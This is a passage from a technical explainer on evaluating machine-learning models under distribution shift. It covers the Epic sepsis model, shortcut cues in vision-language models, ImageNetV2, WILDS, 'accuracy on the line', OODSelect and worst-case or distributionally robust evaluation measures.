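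The last row concerns workflow. Doctors order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, so predictions made after the order may partly reflect that suspicion. Removing them lowered the AUC to 0.75. The filter may also have changed which patients were counted, because a measure of how many warnings were correct improved at the same time. Each of these drops could occur even if the model had not learned a false cue, so retraining it to ignore spurious features would not necessarily fix them.

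Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022, with a new type of model, a new definition of sepsis and the option of tuning it on each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 visits across four health systems. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the second version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. All four systems had tuned the second version locally, so the comparison can't separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the new design. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

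Even the improved model needed checking at each hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alert threshold had to be 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied Emory's setting could miss many of the cases it expected to catch. The model also gave no reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count. The AUC excluded the sepsis cases this affected, which made up 30% of cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. How many patients the model can help therefore depends partly on how quickly a hospital runs blood tests, which the AUC does not measure.

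### Do large vision-language models still use shortcuts?

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, learn from far more varied data than a pneumonia classifier does, so a false cue from one source might matter less to them. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested this on 15 models, the newest from early 2025. They began with 11,225 questions from existing benchmarks that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out 194 errors that a misleading cue seemed to explain. In one, the photograph shows a person walking with ski poles, and GPT-4o answers that the person is skiing.

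To check each explanation, the researchers generated ten images with the suspected cue and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. They kept the 124 questions where the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points in any of three models. Comparing the same question with and without the cue gives more direct evidence than a low score does. But with only ten images of each kind, a model that got half of them right regardless of the cue would show a gap that large by chance about 13% of the time. Each question also had three chances to qualify, so some of the 124 cues may not actually lower accuracy.

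On the 124 original photographs, the models scored between 15% and 38%, below the 41% expected from guessing. On randomly chosen questions from the same benchmarks, they scored between 64% and 85%. GPT-4o's 15% is weak evidence because the researchers chose questions it had got wrong. They didn't use OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose the questions, yet these models scored only 29% and 27%. Scores that far below chance suggest that both models tended to pick the same wrong answers as GPT-4o. On the generated images with the cue, o3 scored 50% and GPT-4o scored 47%.

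Telling GPT-4o to look for misleading cues and answer without them raised its accuracy on the original photographs from 16% to 42% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by only two points. Further training produced a larger gain for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, which the researchers trained on generated images with some of the cues and tested on photographs with others. Its accuracy on those photographs rose from 35% to 78%, so it had learned something more general than a list of cues to avoid. But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81% to 67%.

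Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that part of models' ordinary accuracy may come from shortcuts. That fits the Waterbirds results, where balanced training slightly lowered accuracy on birds against their usual background. Another possible explanation is that the model learned to avoid whichever answer looked most obvious, because the cue in the generated training images always pointed to a wrong answer. On ordinary questions, the obvious answer is usually right. When the researchers mixed ordinary questions into the training, the model scored 65% on photographs with unfamiliar cues and 74% on ordinary questions, which recovered about half of the loss.

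## What does testing on shifted data add?

A model's ordinary error puts only a loose limit, c·R_P(f), on its error under another distribution Q. The limit comes from reweighting, as in importance sampling. If P can produce everything that Q can, the error under Q is an average over P in which each example counts according to the ratio Q(x,y)/P(x,y), and c is the largest value of that ratio:

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\frac{Q(x,y)}{P(x,y)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right] \le c\,R_P(f)$$

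The error reaches this limit only if every mistake falls on the examples that have become most common, as happened with the night scenes. For a model with an ordinary error of 1%, the limit reaches 100% when c is 100, so it no longer rules out any error rate.

There is no such limit if Q includes examples that P never produces, but *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes an older kind of bound that still applies. It limits the change in accuracy to the total variation distance between P and Q, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of examples. If 5% of Q is entirely new and the rest is distributed exactly as in P, the distance is 0.05 and the error can rise by at most five percentage points. But for real images the distance is often close to its maximum of 1. Zech's network could almost always identify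 which hospital an X-ray came from, so the two hospitals' distributions barely overlap, and the bound allows almost any error at the second hospital. Learning more requires testing the model on labelled data from Q or a similar distribution.

### Collecting a test set again

The mildest shift that researchers have studied closely arose when a team tried to avoid any shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the steps that had produced the ImageNet test images. They gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals and paid online workers to pick the ones that showed the named object. The new test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images. The team also collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

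Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model tested dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop in accuracy. Random variation was too small to explain it, since 10,000 images give a 95% confidence interval of about one percentage point either way. Overfitting to the old test images would have hurt the newest models most, because researchers had tuned them after years of reusing those images, but these models lost slightly less than the older ones. That left a difference between the old and new distributions. To show how easily one could arise, the team built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs, all with correct labels, and changed only the rule for choosing images.

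| Rule for choosing images | Average share of workers who picked the image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the rates of the original test images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers picked it | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-picked images in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changed accuracy by 14 points. This is about as large as the gap between the best and worst of the study's post-AlexNet convolutional networks (AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest). Workers picked the original test images 71% of the time, so by this measure the matched version should have been no harder. Its images were harder for the models in some other way, which Recht and colleagues could not identify. In an initial check on CIFAR-10, people did about equally well on the old and new images.

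### Corrupted images and new places

An easier method is to corrupt existing test images. To create ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote programs that add 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's images, including noise, blur, fog, frost and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. D'Amour and colleagues took the pixelated and blurred images in their seed experiment from ImageNet-C.

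Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided a model's errors by AlexNet's. If E is the error rate at severity s of corruption k, the corruption error is

$$CE_k(f) = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,k}(f)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,k}(\text{AlexNet})}$$

and the overall score is the mean over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition. ResNet-50 had an error of 23.9% on clean images, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%, a reduction of 45%. Its mean corruption error was 76.7%, a reduction of only 23%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich compared how much accuracy the networks lost, rather than how much they had left, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet. They asked researchers not to train on the corruptions, because the test is supposed to measure how models handle unfamiliar damage.

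The third method uses data from places or institutions missing from the training data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten such datasets, assembled with the help of specialists in each field. The table shows five of them.

| Task | What changes | Score on familiar data | Score on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides (Camelyon17) | New hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
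| Naming animals in automatic photographs (iWildCam) | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Classifying land use from satellites (FMoW) | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Completing computer code (Py150) | New code repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Detecting toxic comments (CivilComments) | Worst demographic group instead of the average | 92.2% | 56.0% |

(The iWildCam scores are macro F1, which combines false alarms and missed cases and gives every species equal weight. The others are accuracies.)

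A model may score lower on new data because that data is harder, rather than because of the shift. Koh and colleagues give the example of counting wheat heads, which is difficult in densely planted fields even for a model trained on them. A fairer comparison tests two models on the same new data, one trained only on the old data and one trained on a mixture of old and new. On the wheat dataset, the model trained on the mixture scored 63.3% and the other 49.6%, a difference of nearly 14 points due to the training data. The 23-point gap on Camelyon17 comes from the simpler comparison between two sets of hospitals, so harder slides could explain some of it.

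These gaps are also larger than a typical shift would cause, because Koh and colleagues chose the datasets for their large drops. They left out datasets where a real shift made little difference, such as one for recognising objects in driving scenes from different locations. They tried three training methods designed for shifted data, which mostly did no better than ordinary training. The exception was CivilComments, where Group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy from 56% to 70%.

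These past drops don't measure how much accuracy a 2026 model would lose. They are also less informative about current models, many of which train on huge collections of web data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that vision-language models may already have trained on the public datasets used in such tests. If so, a small gap between a model's accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 might show only that it had trained on both.

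### Accuracy on the line

The drops seem to count against ordinary test sets, but the same experiments supplied the best argument for them. Recht and colleagues found that the models kept almost the same order on the new images. For ImageNet, a straight line predicted the new accuracy from the old one:

$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

A model that scores 75% on the old images should score about 63% on the new ones, and a model that scores 80% should score about 69%. The old test therefore ranks the two models correctly, but it overstates their accuracy on the new images by about 11 or 12 points.

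Miller and colleagues tested how general this pattern is, using more than 3,000 models and 100,000 evaluations. They plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary data against its accuracy on shifted data, after converting both with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2, which spreads out the scores near 100%. On this scale the models often fell very close to a straight line, a relationship called *accuracy on the line*. The R² in the table is the share of the variation in shifted scores that the line explains.

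| Ordinary data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A second re-collected test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Animal photographs (iWildCam), pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Animal photographs (iWildCam), models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

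Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training images, fell on the same line as modern networks. Training a model for longer, changing its size or giving it more data from the same source moved it along the line but not off it. Researchers see a similar tendency in language models. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats this tendency as well known, so it removes the effect of ordinary performance before checking whether results on different shifted test sets agree, which is not guaranteed.

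Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a line could arise, as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Every image has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill s. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation d, and the chance of a right answer depends on skill minus difficulty, the classifier's accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-m}{\sqrt{d^2+1}}\right)$$

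Suppose the original images have m = 0 and d = 1. A classifier with skill 1 is right on 76% of them, and one with skill 1.5 is right on 86%. If the new images are harder, with m = 0.5, the two scores fall to 64% and 76%. The better classifier stays ahead, and its accuracy falls less. On the probit scale, all classifiers tested on these two sets lie exactly on a line. The important assumption is that more skill makes a right answer more likely on every image.

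Miller and colleagues proved a related result for simple linear classifiers that separate two clouds of points. When the clouds move in a random direction, the classifiers' accuracies before and after the move lie close to a line on the probit scale. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction any given classifier relies on, so the move changes all the classifiers' accuracies by nearly the same rule. The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifiers. If an adversary chooses the direction after studying them, the accuracies can stop following a line.

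### Effective robustness

If most models lie on a line, a higher score on shifted data may show only that a model is better in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that scores 80% on ordinary data and 75% on shifted data, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second does slightly better on the shifted data but loses 14 points instead of five. To separate the two qualities, they defined *effective robustness* as

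$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_Q(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_P(f)\big)$$

where β gives the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary model with the same in-distribution accuracy. With the ImageNet line above, a model that scores 80% on the old images and 70% on the new ones has an effective robustness of about 1.4 points.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Models trained in the standard way lay close to the line on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, and most techniques for improving robustness did not raise models above it. The main exception was training on much more data. On ImageNetV2, the best models trained this way were 1.1 to 2.1 points above the line, but one trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below it. In the best case, extra data reduced the drop from 8.6 points to 7.5.

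A model can also rise above the line while its accuracy falls on both the standard and the shifted data. Some networks in the study were trained on images altered to fool them, which protects against such attacks. When the test counted the worst answer among neighbouring frames of a video, these networks were on average 6.7 points above the line. But they had lost so much standard accuracy that the ResNet-50 versions still did 8.5 points worse on those frames than a ResNet-50 without this training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the change in shifted accuracy, and call a technique useful only if it both moves a model above the line and raises its shifted accuracy.

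Results on ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, followed a different pattern. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance. Among stronger models, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. Because the photographs were chosen from one model's mistakes, the test was very hard for that model and its predecessors but much less so for later models.

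Where the relation holds, a developer who has several models and no shifted data can choose the one with the best ordinary score. This helps because nobody can label data from every future hospital. The ordinary score alone still doesn't show how far accuracy will fall, because finding the line requires testing several models on the shifted data. It also can't separate models whose ordinary scores are equal. D'Amour's retrained networks differed by several points on pixelated images, a spread that would hardly reduce the R² of a line running from 20% to 80%.

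### Exceptions to the line

Miller and colleagues reported several exceptions. For CIFAR-10 images with random noise added independently to each pixel, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the images, which fits their theory. For iWildCam, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch. The Camelyon17 tissue slides showed no clear line. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is equivalent to guessing, to 95% at the new one.

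If in-distribution (ID) accuracy isn't correlated with out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, the ordinary test score doesn't show which models will do better on shifted data. The ranking could also be reversed, if the models with higher ordinary scores get their extra accuracy from a spurious cue that misleads them elsewhere. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked for such reversals in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that Koh's team had trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds. For each, they retrained only the last layer, using ten new seeds and stopping after one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. In nearly all ten groups, varying the number of passes produced models whose accuracy at the new hospital tended to be lower when their accuracy at the familiar hospitals was higher.

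The range of ordinary scores was narrow, so the pattern was sometimes hard to see. Teney and colleagues repeated the retraining with a method that produces 24 classifiers at once and penalises them for relying on the same features. These classifiers covered a wider range of scores, which made the falling pattern obvious. In some groups, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with the ordinary score and then fell.

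They also explain how earlier researchers could have missed this. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and put all ten groups on one chart, the falling patterns disappeared. The points formed a vertical band because the models had similar ordinary scores but widely varying shifted ones. Many studies train every model for a fixed time, or discard models that don't have the best ordinary score, even though those may be the ones that do best on shifted data.

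Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns in four of five further datasets. In one, models predicted the subject of research papers from their abstracts, and the shifted data came from a different period. Another was Waterbirds, which is weaker evidence about natural data because researchers built it to contain a misleading background. They suggest that mild shifts tend to produce a rising line and larger shifts a vertical band or a falling line, while the most extreme shifts leave every model with a low score. They call this ordering informal and say it is hard to estimate how common inverse patterns are. A developer therefore can't assume a rising line in advance, but the results don't show that ordinary scores usually mislead.

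### Searching inside the shifted data

Salaudeen and colleagues asked whether a rising line could result from averaging. A shifted test set contains many kinds of examples, and better models might do worse on some of them even as their overall score improves. Nobody had labelled those kinds, so the team developed a method called OODSelect to search for them.

They first train hundreds or thousands of models on the ordinary data, varying the design and the training, and record each one's ordinary accuracy. They then run every model on every shifted example and note whether it was right. Finally, they choose a subset of a fixed size S on which ordinary accuracy and shifted accuracy are as negatively correlated as possible:

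$$\min_{s}\ \text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_P,\ \text{acc}_s\big) \quad\text{subject to } s \text{ containing } S \text{ examples}$$

Here acc_P and acc_s list all the models' accuracies on the ordinary data and on the subset, converted with the probit function. There are too many possible subsets to try them all, so the method gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually, with a penalty if they don't add up to S.

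For chest X-rays, the team trained 1,800 models on four public collections to tell whether an image showed any abnormality. The shifted data were 71,433 images from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another institution. Across models, the correlation between accuracy on ordinary and shifted data was 0.86 for all the images and −0.60 for a selected subset of 55,000. The paper's appendix reports −0.46 for a subset of that size and −0.83 for one of 50,000, so the correlation on the selected subsets is negative in each case, but its exact strength is uncertain.

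For each dataset, the next table shows the largest subset that the team counted as inverse, meaning a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The table uses the appendix figures where they are available.

| Shifted data | Examples | Share in the inverse subset | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new institution | 71,433 | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
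| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17), hospital 5 | 146,722 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Photographs from another collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17), hospital 4 | 129,838 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Animals at a new camera (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
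| Sketches, after training on other styles (PACS) | 3,929 | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The last column compares only the order of the models, which matters most when choosing between them and is less sensitive to a few extreme models. Salaudeen and colleagues say their conclusions stay the same with this measure. That is true of five rows, but the rank correlation is positive for PACS and one of the Camelyon17 hospitals, so the evidence for a reversed order is weak there.

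The choice of models probably explains much of the difference between the high correlations for Camelyon17 as a whole and Miller's finding of no clear line. A pool that runs from very poor models to very good ones can have a high correlation even if there is none among the good ones. Developers usually choose among good models, where the overall correlation is least informative.

### Were the subsets chosen to show the effect?

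OODSelect searches for inverse subsets, so it is unsurprising that it finds some. With only two models, it would almost always find one. Suppose model A is right on 700 of 1,000 shifted images and model B on 760. Both are right on 600, only A on 100, only B on 160, and neither on 140. Removing 61 of the images that only B got right leaves 939, of which A gets 700 right and B gets 699. B therefore does worse on a subset containing 94% of the data, although it is better overall and the two models are both right or both wrong on 740 of the 939 images.

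Even with many models, chance could produce a subset on which good models happened to make mistakes. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to choose the subset and 20% to tune the method, then calculated the correlation on the remaining 20%. If the negative correlation were due to chance, it would disappear on models that weren't used to choose the subset. On the X-rays, they also tried a stricter split that placed each family of network designs entirely in either the selection or the final test. The correlation became weaker, but the conclusion held.

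Random subsets of 55,000 X-rays, the same size as OODSelect's, had a correlation of 0.84, almost the same as the whole set. Difficulty was a more serious alternative explanation, because images that every model gets wrong might weaken the correlation without containing any misleading cue. But the 55,000 X-rays that models most often got wrong also had a correlation of 0.84. For the hardest 7,500, the correlation fell to −0.44, compared with −0.98 for the 7,500 that OODSelect selected. For hospital 5 in Camelyon17, however, the correlation was −0.44 for the hardest 5,000 images and −0.43 for the selected 5,000, so difficulty may explain the results for the smaller subsets there.

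Together, the controls make chance an unlikely explanation for the X-ray result. They also count against the simple picture of skill and difficulty. If more skill made a right answer more likely on every image, no choice of images would give a reliably negative correlation on new models.

The size of the subsets is easier to misread. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the model with the best average performance "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". As the example with models A and B shows, such a subset can include many images that all the models get right. The 77% means that the rising trend on the X-rays disappears without the other 23%, not that better models failed on 55,000 patients. A correlation also measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far,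 so even −0.99 could describe a loss of a fraction of a point.

It is also hard to tell which patients are affected. The team split the models but not the images, and OODSelect returns a list of images rather than a rule a hospital could apply to new patients. Healthy images made up 39% of the X-ray subset and 38% of the full set, so the subset didn't consist only of images with the same label. Less common conditions of the lung's lining, grouped as one category, made up 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. That difference was statistically significant but far too small to define the subset. When the team had language and vision models describe the subsets in other datasets, the descriptions were inconsistent.

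Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the inverse subsets to spurious correlations. Labelling is another possible cause, since a more accurate model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label, and hospitals label X-rays by different rules. However, their results for vision-language models not specially trained on the X-ray collections make labelling less likely to be the full explanation. Among these models, the correlation on the selected images was at least 0.94. If most of the labels in the subset were wrong, the better models should have done worse on it. The researchers warn that this result does not show that vision-language models resist spurious cues, because neither set of X-rays is clearly the ordinary one for these models.

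### Is it possible to skip the labels?

A hospital would like to know whether its data follow a rising line before paying to label them. Researchers have proposed many ways of predicting accuracy from unlabelled data, for example from how confident a model is or how often different models agree. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. It counted a method as effective if the rank correlation between the method's predictions and the models' true accuracies was above 0.7.

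Nine of the ten methods were effective on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but at most one was effective on three datasets, including Waterbirds and the CheXpert X-rays, where models were tested on the group most affected by a spurious cue. The method based on agreement between models had a rank correlation of 0.996 on ImageNetV2 and −0.637 on Camelyon17, where it tended to rank the worst models first. These methods are therefore most reliable on the shifts where the ordinary score already ranks the models well.

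Labelled data from the new setting can show whether a model's accuracy holds there, and detecting a large drop doesn't take many examples. Suppose accuracy has fallen from 93% to 70%, as in Camelyon17. A random sample of 100 labelled cases, each from a different patient, will usually give a 95% interval of about nine points either way, which is narrow enough to reveal the drop.

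## Why is shift testing still an estimate against a reference distribution?

A labelled sample from a new hospital is better evidence of how a model will do there than the original test set, but it still only estimates an average loss over one distribution. The original test set estimates R_P(f), the average loss over data like the training data, while the new sample estimates R_Q(f), the average loss over the new hospital's patients. In each case the tester has chosen a *reference distribution*, the distribution of inputs against which an error rate is defined and estimated. Rostamzadeh and colleagues argued in 2021 that replacing one reference distribution with another leaves the main weaknesses of testing in place.

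### The case against averages

They argue that because a score under Q is an average, it is most sensitive to common inputs and least sensitive to the rare ones in Q's tail, yet the worst outcomes may come from the tail. They cite Meltdown, a processor flaw that let a program read memory it had no permission to access. Ordinary use gave no sign of the flaw, but an attacker who knew of it could exploit it at will.

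They also claim that this way of testing "actively discourages" researchers and developers from looking for corner cases. Fixing a failure that affects one input in a million can improve accuracy by at most one millionth, so a team that wants a higher score will work on something else.

The paper announces six shortcomings but has headings for only five. The first heading covers two separate assumptions, which may account for the sixth.

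| Shortcoming | Example or consequence |
|---|---|
| Every example has the same weight | If few test images contain people, errors on those images hardly affect the score |
| The score ignores context | Missing a stop sign counts the same whether or not a cyclist is nearby |
| Every failure has the same weight | Mistaking a person for an animal counts the same as mistaking a cat for a dog |
| Testers overlook corner cases | They report how many examples failed, but often not which ones or whether the failures have a pattern |
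| Testing is not an integrated process | Tests for fairness or sensitivity to small changes exist, but as separate efforts |
| No standard record exists | Users cannot find out which tests a model passed and which it failed |

Rostamzadeh and colleagues take much of their advice on testing from software engineering, and offer it as a set of considerations rather than a procedure. They recommend that testers write tests for the corner cases of their task and rank each possible failure by its severity where the model will be used. Testers should also check whether failures fall more heavily on some groups of people, and test the model together with the other components of its system. Developers should plan tests from the moment they choose a problem, write down the desired behaviour as test cases, and involve people with different perspectives, including those the system will affect. They should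 then publish fuller results, explain how they built the test cases, and document any audits.

The 2021 paper is a short position paper with no experiments. A year later, the same four researchers and Katherine Heller sampled 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing, computer vision and medical imaging for *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022). Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the training distribution and 53 used other test data, with some using both. Only 26 gave error bars or a similar measure of uncertainty. Few broke their results down by subgroup, and none analysed fairness. This fits the claim that researchers neglect the tail, but it can't show that average scores are the cause. Labelling rare cases is expensive, and reviewers may prefer new methods to careful testing.

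Hutchinson and colleagues also list what someone must assume in order to treat test accuracy as a sign that a model suits an application:

- only the consequences of using the model matter;
- the tester can ignore the wider setting;
- the input stops mattering once the model has given its answer;
- all benefits and harms fit on one numerical scale;
- all failures are equally bad;
- the test data resemble the data in use.

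They point out that some robustness tests drop only the last assumption. That describes accuracy on ImageNetV2 well, but it describes WILDS less well. WILDS scores models by their accuracy on the worst region for satellite images and the worst demographic group for toxic comments, so high accuracy on a common group can't hide low accuracy on a rare one. Within the worst region, though, the score is still a plain average.

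### From an average to the worst case

A tester who distrusts any single Q could consider many of them and report the worst result. *Distributionally robust evaluation* does this, judging a model by its highest expected error over a set 𝒰 of distributions near P. Going one step further, a tester could drop probabilities altogether and report the largest loss on any input in a stated set S. That gives four possible measures, from the most forgiving to the strictest:

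$$R_P(f),\qquad R_Q(f),\qquad \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}} R_Q(f),\qquad \max_{(x,y)\in S}\ell(f(x),y)$$

The result for the worst distribution depends on what 𝒰 contains. Suppose it contains every Q that makes no example more than 1/a times as common as it is under P. To push the average loss as high as possible, an adversary would give the maximum weight to the examples with the highest loss, and continue down the list until the probabilities added up to 1. At a weight of 1/a, that happens after a share a of P. The worst distribution is therefore just the worst share a of the original data:

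$$\max_{Q\,\le\,P/a} R_Q(f) \;=\; \text{mean loss on the worst share } a \text{ of } P$$

Investors use the same quantity, under the name *conditional value at risk*, to describe how much a portfolio loses in its worst outcomes.

With a right-or-wrong loss the answer is even simpler. If the model's errors make up less than a share a of the data, they all fit into the worst share and fill a fraction R_P(f)/a of it. If they make up more, the worst share contains nothing but errors. As Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, show, the worst-case error is

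$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{R_P(f)}{a}\right\}$$

A model with 1% error therefore has 100% error under some distribution that makes no example more than 100 times as common as before. That distribution consists of exactly the cases the model gets wrong. Some permitted distribution always reaches the ceiling c·R_P(f) on shifted error, up to 100%.

But the formula also lets anyone who knows the ordinary error calculate the worst-case error without another test, so this evaluation adds no information. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proves a similar result for sets 𝒰 that limit the overall divergence between Q and P rather than the ratio at each example. With a right-or-wrong loss, the worst-case error ranks models exactly as the ordinary error does, until it reaches 100% and no longer separates them. The adversary can only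 move probability from examples the model gets right to examples it gets wrong, and the resulting error depends only on how often the model was wrong to begin with. Two models with the same ordinary error therefore have the same worst-case error, even if one of them relies on a spurious cue.

Zhai and colleagues found an exception for systems that choose their answers partly at random. If five models are each 90% accurate and never err on the same example, each has 100% error on its worst tenth of the data. A system that picks one of the five at random for each input has 20% error on its worst tenth. It makes as many errors on average as any one of the models but spreads them over more inputs, so lower error on the worst share of the data does not necessarily mean less harm.

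### Which changes should count?

The worst case becomes informative once the tester restricts how the data may change, as the two driving models from the earlier example show. In 10,000 images, model A misses all 50 night pedestrians and makes 50 other errors, while model B misses one night pedestrian and makes 109 other errors. The table treats those counts as exact error rates.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
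|---|---|---|
| Average error on the original mix | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Average error with no night pedestrians | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Average error with 10% night pedestrians | 10.5% | 1.2% |
| Worst error if any image can become up to 50 times as common | 50% | 55% |
| Worst error if only whole groups can become up to 50 times as common | 25.4% | 1.3% |
| Largest cost of a single error | 1,000 | 1,000 |

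Two tests on shifted data rank models A and B in opposite orders. When an adversary can make any image more common, model A still comes out slightly ahead. Model B wins clearly only when the adversary has to change the share of night pedestrians as a whole and can't pick out individual errors. A tester who chooses a mix with more night pedestrians will also find the problem with model A, but will probably choose that mix only after thinking of night pedestrians.

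Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, turn this restriction into a general method. The tester chooses attributes Z, such as age and race, and the method first estimates the average loss for each combination of attributes:

$$\mu(Z)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)\mid Z\right]$$

It then reports the mean of μ(Z) over the worst share a of the data. The tester doesn't have to list the groups in advance, and Z can include continuous quantities. The tester can also calculate how small the share can get before its loss becomes unacceptable. However, the tester has to estimate μ(Z), usually by training a second model to predict the first one's losses.

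Li and colleagues compared four methods for predicting the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can differ tenfold between patients. The methods performed about equally well, both on average over 4,788 patients and on the worst 5%, where the loss was as much as six times the average. The team chose 5% to match the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

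A second experiment used the FMoW satellite images. On images from the training years, four models had accuracies of 59% to 61%. A network called DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, so an ordinary test would have ranked it first. A model built on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures, had the lowest loss on the worst share of the images, defined by their metadata. On images from later years, the CLIP model was the most accurate, with 56% overall and 38% in Africa. The other three had 51% to 53% overall and 31% to 33% in Africa.

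This is encouraging because the tester needed no data from the later years. But the experiment covered only one dataset and four models, and the team chose CLIP partly because other researchers had already found it robust. The experiment also used a loss that penalises confident mistakes more than less confident ones. If it had simply counted errors and left the reweighting unrestricted, the result of Hu and colleagues would have applied, and the worst-case ranking would have matched the ordinary one.

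P remains the reference distribution whatever a and Z the tester chooses. It determines how common each example was before the reweighting, and an input with zero probability under P also has zero probability under every permitted Q, no matter how small a is.

The largest loss over a set S avoids this because it does not depend on how common each input is, but it also loses detail. Under a right-or-wrong loss, it is 1 for every model that makes at least one mistake in S, which on a large enough set means almost every model. Weighting mistakes by severity doesn't fix this in the driving example. Both models score 1,000, because one missed pedestrian is enough to reach the maximum and the other 49 make no difference.

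### Robust accuracy is an average too

Research on adversarial examples (inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error) seems at first to have escaped the average. Its main measure is *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each one by up to a small amount ε. Written out, it is

$$1-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\right]$$

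In an adversarial test, the attacker looks for the worst small change δ to each reference input, and the tester then averages the outcomes over P. If robust accuracy is 90% on 10,000 images, an attacker can make the model misclassify the other 1,000. Those errors all count the same, whether the images show pedestrians or parked cars, and whether the attacker needs the full ε or a tenth of it. The average leaves out inputs that don't resemble any test image.

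Testers usually can't compute the inner maximum exactly either. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) points out that standard collections of attacks fall short of the true worst case by an unknown amount. A failed attack doesn't prove that no attack would succeed, so the measured robust accuracy may be too high.

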